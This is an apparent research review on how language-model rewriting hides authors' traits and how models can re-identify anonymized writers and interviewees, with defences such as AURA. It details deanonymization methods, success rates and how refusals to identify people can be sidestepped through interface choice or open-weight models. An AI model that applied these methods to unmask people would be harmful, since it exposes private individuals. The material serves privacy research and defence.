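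Chen and Chen make the same criticism and test what retraining can recover, but they study the tone of messages rather than the writers' traits. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", and a classifier's toxicity rating fell from 0.93 to 0.01.

This model changed 36% of the words in the test messages. The classifier kept 42% of its ability to rank messages by toxicity and 67% of its ability to rank them by politeness. Retraining on polished messages recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity and 54% for politeness. The remaining information was either gone from the messages or too hard for a classifier of that size to learn from about 4,000 examples. Telling a language model that the messages had been polished recovered only 6% of the loss.

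Retraining can recover more for authorship. In Utpala and colleagues' test on film reviews, it restored about 80% of the accuracy that the attacker had lost to ChatGPT's paraphrases. If retraining recovered 39% to 80% of the loss for gender, F1 would rise from 0.623 to between 0.65 and 0.68, close to the 0.694 on the original speeches. This is only a rough estimate, because traits may behave differently from both tone and authorship.

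The attackers were also weak by current standards. The embeddings came from a 2022 OpenAI model. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 8B without further training, but it identified gender no better than chance, even from the original speeches. A leading model of late 2026 would probably infer more from both the original and the rewritten speeches.

The effect of a rewrite also depends on how much of the text the assistant changes. Chen and Chen found that Qwen3 14B changed only 10% of the words and left all six social signals they measured, such as politeness and distress, almost intact. Across all their tests, changing another 10% of the words reduced the toxicity signal by 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8, but reduced the signals for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic by less than one point each.

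### What the user keeps and what others lose

Polishing a text to hide attributes takes the user almost no effort and seems to keep most of the content. Sourati and colleagues found that the embeddings of the original and polished texts were very similar, and four of the researchers gave 20 pairs of Reddit texts an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of meaning. However, this check was small, and the raters knew the purpose of the study. According to Chen and Chen's summary, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found larger changes in essays. Even when asked for minimal edits, language models made the writers' positions more neutral and doubled the density of emotional words.

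Keeping the content also limits the protection. An assistant asked only to polish the comment about the MBA would probably leave in "MBA", the clearest clue.

Rewriting that protects a user's privacy can make the text less useful to psychologists, who study personality and mental health partly through the words people use. A press summary from Nature Asia (2026) warns that assessments based on language could become less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment. The evidence for this is mixed. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations, and polishing reduced the difference to 0.09. But the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words in the students' essays hardly changed (0.190 before and 0.199 after). Some of the correlations that the researchers count as lost also hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion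 and pronouns, for instance, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant. The study did not test any clinical diagnosis.

The clearest harm is to moderators who look for hostile messages. Chen and Chen simulated a group in which half of the senders polished their messages with Llama 3.1 8B. A toxicity ranking identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who used the model.

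Polishing may also make everyone sound more like dominant groups. Sourati and colleagues infer this from the classifiers' drift towards "older" and "male", but the drift may partly reflect how classifiers respond to unfamiliar text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) offers more direct evidence from research abstracts by speakers of eight language varieties, including American and British English. One classifier identified the variety correctly for 72.8% of abstracts published up to 2015 and 63.3% of those from 2023 to 2025, where guessing would achieve 12.5%. With another classifier, the F1 score for British English fell from 0.565 to 0.235, mostly because it misclassified British abstracts as American.

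Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and the researchers link it to the better translation software available from 2016. But when they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, identification fell by more than it had over the whole period. They had not trained their classifiers on rewritten abstracts, so an attacker who did might still recover some of the authors' language backgrounds. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) accepts that some standardisation helps people understand each other, but warns that it makes less common forms of language harder to find.

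## Recognising the person after the text has been anonymized

Most rewriting methods try to hide attributes such as age or location one at a time, but some attackers mainly want to know who wrote the text. Re-identification means linking an anonymous text to a named person or to another account. It can succeed even after rewriting has made every attribute hard to guess, because several vague facts together may fit only one person.

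### How attributes add up to a person

In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 census to estimate that just three facts, postcode, gender and date of birth, were probably enough to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, the figure Wang cites.

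One of Sweeney's examples is a list of 54,805 voters. Two genders, five postcodes and 100 years of birth dates give 2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 possible combinations, almost seven for each voter. If voters fell into these combinations at random, about 86% of voters would have a combination that nobody else on the list had.

Making one fact vaguer helps a lot if the attacker has few others. According to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, replacing the postcode with the town lowers the national share from 87% to 53%, and replacing it with the county lowers the share to 18%. On the voter list, giving only the month and year of birth leaves 12,000 combinations, and about 1% of voters would be unique. But if the text also reveals the person's occupation, and there are 100 equally common occupations, the number of combinations rises to 1.2 million and about 96% of voters would again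 be unique.

A rewrite that blurs every attribute slightly can still leave the person recognisable. Suppose the text reveals eight facts, each true of one American in ten. If the facts are independent, all eight are true of one person in 100 million, or three or four people in the country. Real facts are correlated, so more people would fit, but a long interview can contain dozens of facts.

Tests of attribute inference can miss the risk of re-identification. An attacker who cannot tell whether someone is 52 or 58 has failed to infer their age but can still rule out everyone under 50. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of checking altered text only for explicit identifiers. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead scores anonymization tools by the remaining risk of re-identification, using synthetic texts based on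 US demographic statistics.

### Linking accounts by what people write about

Re-identifying someone from ordinary posts used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that language models can now do much of this work. They tested this on accounts whose owners they already knew, and on single Reddit histories that they had split in two. Because their attacker could decline to answer, they report both recall, the share of people it linked correctly, and precision, the share of its claims that were right. The best result was 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near-zero recall for the best method without a language model.

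One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and account handles from the information about each user, but kept details such as employers and interests. An attacker with web search still named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. Removing only these identifiers is a weak text-level defence, and it left two thirds of the people identifiable. The researchers did not test any stronger form of rewriting.

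People who write more are much easier to identify. When the researchers matched Reddit users only by their opinions of films, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% for people who had mentioned at least ten. A larger pool of candidates gives only limited protection. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000 lowered recall only from 68.3% to 55.2%.

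Lermen and colleagues warn that these rates may overestimate how often people who are trying to stay anonymous would be identified. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has probably been careless with other details too, and two halves of one Reddit history resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

### Authors a model already knows

An attacker may be able to identify a writer without searching the web. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of unpublished peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, without web access or a list of candidates. For a sample of 2,000 reviews, the researchers also gave it the conference's public list of reviewers, and the share rose to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

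The model also gave the right username for 31% of new Reddit comments. The rate was 2% for people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year, 13% for those with up to 50 posts there and 69% for those with more than 500.

Models can probably do this because these people's writing was in the training data. A model that learns to predict the next word in thousands of comments under one username can also learn which subjects, opinions and turns of phrase go with that name, and recognise them in a text it has never seen. The ICML reviews had never been public, so the model had most likely learned to recognise the reviewers from their papers and other writing.

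AI companies do not publish their training data, so Desai and colleagues could not count how much of each author's writing a model had seen. They had each model rate its familiarity with each author's name from 0 to 3 instead. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. These ratings reflect more than how active someone is. Among Reddit accounts with similar activity, Claude Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar but at most 14% of the rest.

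Opus 5.5 could also imitate some of these users from only a username and the name of a forum. It wrote two imitations of each user, then tried to attribute them in a separate request. It attributed at least one imitation to the right user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might not find them convincing. But the result suggests that the model has learned something specific about these users.

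Deleting old posts does not protect an author from a model already trained on them. Authors who are only slightly familiar to a model are also becoming easier to identify. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% with maximum reasoning effort.

### What paraphrasing hides

Desai and colleagues tested one text-level defence by having Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, rewrite texts to make the style harder to recognise without changing the content. They then checked whether Opus 5.5 and Argon itself could name the authors. The table gives the two models' accuracy in per cent, averaged over two rewrites of each text.

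| Texts | Attacker | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Both models | 41 | 15–16 |
| Public peer reviews | Both models | 21–24 | 15 |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Fiction | Argon | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7 | 31.4 |

Paraphrasing prevented more than 60% of the identifications for private reviews but only about 10% for research papers. The private reviews in this test came from six researchers, so the large reduction for reviews may partly reflect how recognisable their styles were. A paper's subject can reveal its authors regardless of the wording. In another test, Opus 5.5 received only the title and abstract for each of 34 recent papers and named two people likely to be working on the problem. For 53% of the papers, at least one of them was an author.

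Paraphrasing was least effective at hiding authors who were very familiar to the model. Opus 5.5 gave that rating to the writers of 34 stories. It named the writers of 32 of these stories before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

These results probably overstate the protection. The paraphrasing test left out Fable 5.2, which identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, and the two attackers it used did not adapt to the paraphrasing.

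### Interviews that researchers want to share

Interview transcripts are especially hard to anonymize because the personal details are often what makes them useful. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews in which Claude asked people how they used AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Tianshi Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the interviews with scientists mentioned a publication, and that a language model with web search matched six of these to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues later identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. The collection contains no names, so both counts depend on the researchers' own checks.

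Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a defence called AURA for such transcripts. Running a search-capable attacker after every edit would be expensive, so AURA uses web search only at the start:

1. A language model with web search looks for details that could identify the interviewee, such as an unusual project. AURA adds these to the eight attributes that Staab and colleagues used. It also summarises what a researcher could learn from the interview.
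2. A loop of attacking and rewriting, similar to Staab and colleagues', removes the evidence for everything on this list. AURA compares the result with the original and turns each changed passage into a blank.
3. A model writes several sets of replacements for the blanks and leaves the rest of the transcript as it was.
4. Other models score each version for leaked attributes, lost content and details that are still too specific. Among the versions with few such details, AURA picks the one that leaks least, and considers lost content only to break a tie.

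The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a particular person or a small group. Three models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from the altered transcripts.

To measure utility, the researchers recorded 340 facts about the interviewees and 732 facts about what they had said, and combined these into 4,758 pairs. A pair might connect someone's profession with a worry about losing skills, the kind of link a social scientist would study. A language model judged how many pairs a reader could still recover.

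| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 (of 53) | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0 |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3 |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7 |
| AURA, GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0 |
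| AURA, Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| DP-MLM, ε = 140 per token | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3 |

A fixed list of attributes is not enough, because it can miss many of the clues that identify people. When AURA used GPT-4.1 with only the eight standard attributes, the three attackers succeeded in 32 of 159 attempts, about as often as against adversarial anonymization (33). Adding the details that the web search had found lowered the number of successes to 10, with almost no further loss of utility.

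AURA's advantage in usefulness is less certain. With the same eight attributes and the same model, it preserved 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs than adversarial anonymization, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 12.7. Most of what AURA removed was about who the interviewees were. In the eight-attribute version with GPT-4.1, a reader could recover 95.1% of the facts about what interviewees had said but only 75.3% of the facts about the interviewees themselves. The rewritten text is therefore more useful for studying opinions about AI than for studying how those opinions differ between professions.

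The detailed instruction for a single rewrite specified what to preserve as well as what to change. Texts rewritten with it kept more of their content than those rewritten with the short instruction, but about twice as many people could still be identified from them. A data holder who compared the two instructions only on usefulness would therefore choose the riskier one.

With only 53 transcripts, even zero successful attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The researchers also selected interviews on which an attack had already worked. Such attacks vary from run to run, so some of the later ones might have failed even without rewriting. This makes every method look somewhat safer than it is, though it should not favour AURA over the others.

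### A test with known identities

Researchers can be certain whether an attacker is right only if they know who was interviewed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore created 822 simulated interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions. They collected facts from web pages these people had linked to. A language model then wrote an interview about AI at work for each person, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Human judges shown 50 of these interviews and 50 real ones could not tell them apart (49.3% correct).

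The five best attackers, all with web search, named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models with downloadable weights did so in 15% to 28% without web search. When the six strongest attackers with web search named someone with high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time.

The sample consists of people with a public profile, including many journalists, filmmakers and company founders, so these rates do not apply to the general population. Even within this group, an attacker on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, research topic and publications are easy to find and together fit one person.

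Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 interviews. They chose these from the interviews in which at least one attacker had succeeded, so the starting accuracy is higher than in the full set. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 attackers and the results for two OpenAI models with web search, released 15 months apart.

| Defence | Characters changed (%) | Average accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 Mini, April 2025 (%) | GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 (%) |
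|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1 | 42.0 | 95.1 |
| Microsoft masking | 0.42 | 62.0 | 26.6 | 79.0 |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 1.50 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 65.0 |
| Paraphrasing risky passages | 0.91 | 48.4 | 16.8 | 72.7 |
| Deleting risky passages | 2.64 | 35.1 | 11.2 | 50.3 |
| Replacing facts with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 46.2 |

A small model was trained on earlier attacks to identify "risky passages", the parts of an interview that gave people away. Deleting these passages protected people much better than masking names and places, because the revealing part was often an ordinary description of someone's role, a project and a period of time. Paraphrasing them was less effective than deleting them, as one would expect if the facts themselves identify the person.

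The false facts, a form of misdirection, stopped all 12 attackers on 44 of the 143 interviews. In other interviews, some attackers noticed that the false facts contradicted the rest, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept the right name. Misdirection can also harm somebody else, because the attacker may name the wrong person. Across the main experiment, attackers named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of the cases where the right name appeared in the search results but they settled on another answer.

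Wen and Li measured how many characters each defence changed, which is a poor guide to how useful the interviews remained. They did not include AURA or adversarial anonymization in this comparison, and all the defences they tried changed very little of the text. More thorough rewriting might have protected more people but made the interviews less useful.

### Better rewriting or restricted access

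One response to these results is to keep rewriting texts but test them against attackers that can search the web. AURA is evidence that this can work. The researchers considered 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews identifiable, and after AURA rewrote them, the strongest of their three attackers could still identify six or seven. That is about 0.6% of the collection, if the other interviews are safe.

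The other response is to allow only restricted access to texts by prolific authors and to detailed personal stories, on the view that no rewrite makes them safe enough to publish. A published text stays available while attackers improve. After risky passages were deleted from the interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini had a success rate of 11.2%, and someone who had tested only that model might have considered the interviews safe. GPT-5.6 Terra had a success rate of 50.3% on the same altered interviews. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to make protection future-proof, and none of the three attackers in their test was among the strongest models of late 2026.

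Researchers who study these attacks already restrict access to their data. Lermen and colleagues did not release their processed datasets or matching code. Wen and Li are withholding their simulated interviews and plan a service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled conditions. A hospital or university could similarly let approved researchers analyse transcripts on its own computers and take away only the results.

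But restricting access does not protect texts that have to reach readers. Researchers need to see the reviews of their papers, and any of them could paste a review into a chatbot. Public forums cannot hide their posts either, although Lermen and colleagues suggest that they could limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying.

AI companies could make their models refuse to identify people, but so far whether a model refuses has depended on how people use it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the programming interface. Wen and Li lowered the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6% by adding an instruction not to identify anyone. An attacker would leave that instruction out, and could also run a model with downloadable weights, which no company supervises.

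The better response depends on how much the author has already published and how much of the story must be kept. Rewriting is a reasonable defence for a short post by someone who has written little online, provided it has passed a test against attackers who can run searches. It removes clues that an attacker could look up, and a model has little prior knowledge of the writer to use instead.

Restricting access is most justified for a detailed interview with a well-known scientist, where the identifying facts are also the ones researchers want to study. A data holder can also rewrite the transcripts before sharing them with approved researchers, so that if the rewriting fails, only a few people can identify the interviewee. People who post under one name for years can't control who reads their posts in this way, and even a careful rewrite of their next post doesn't remove what models have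 already learned from the earlier ones.
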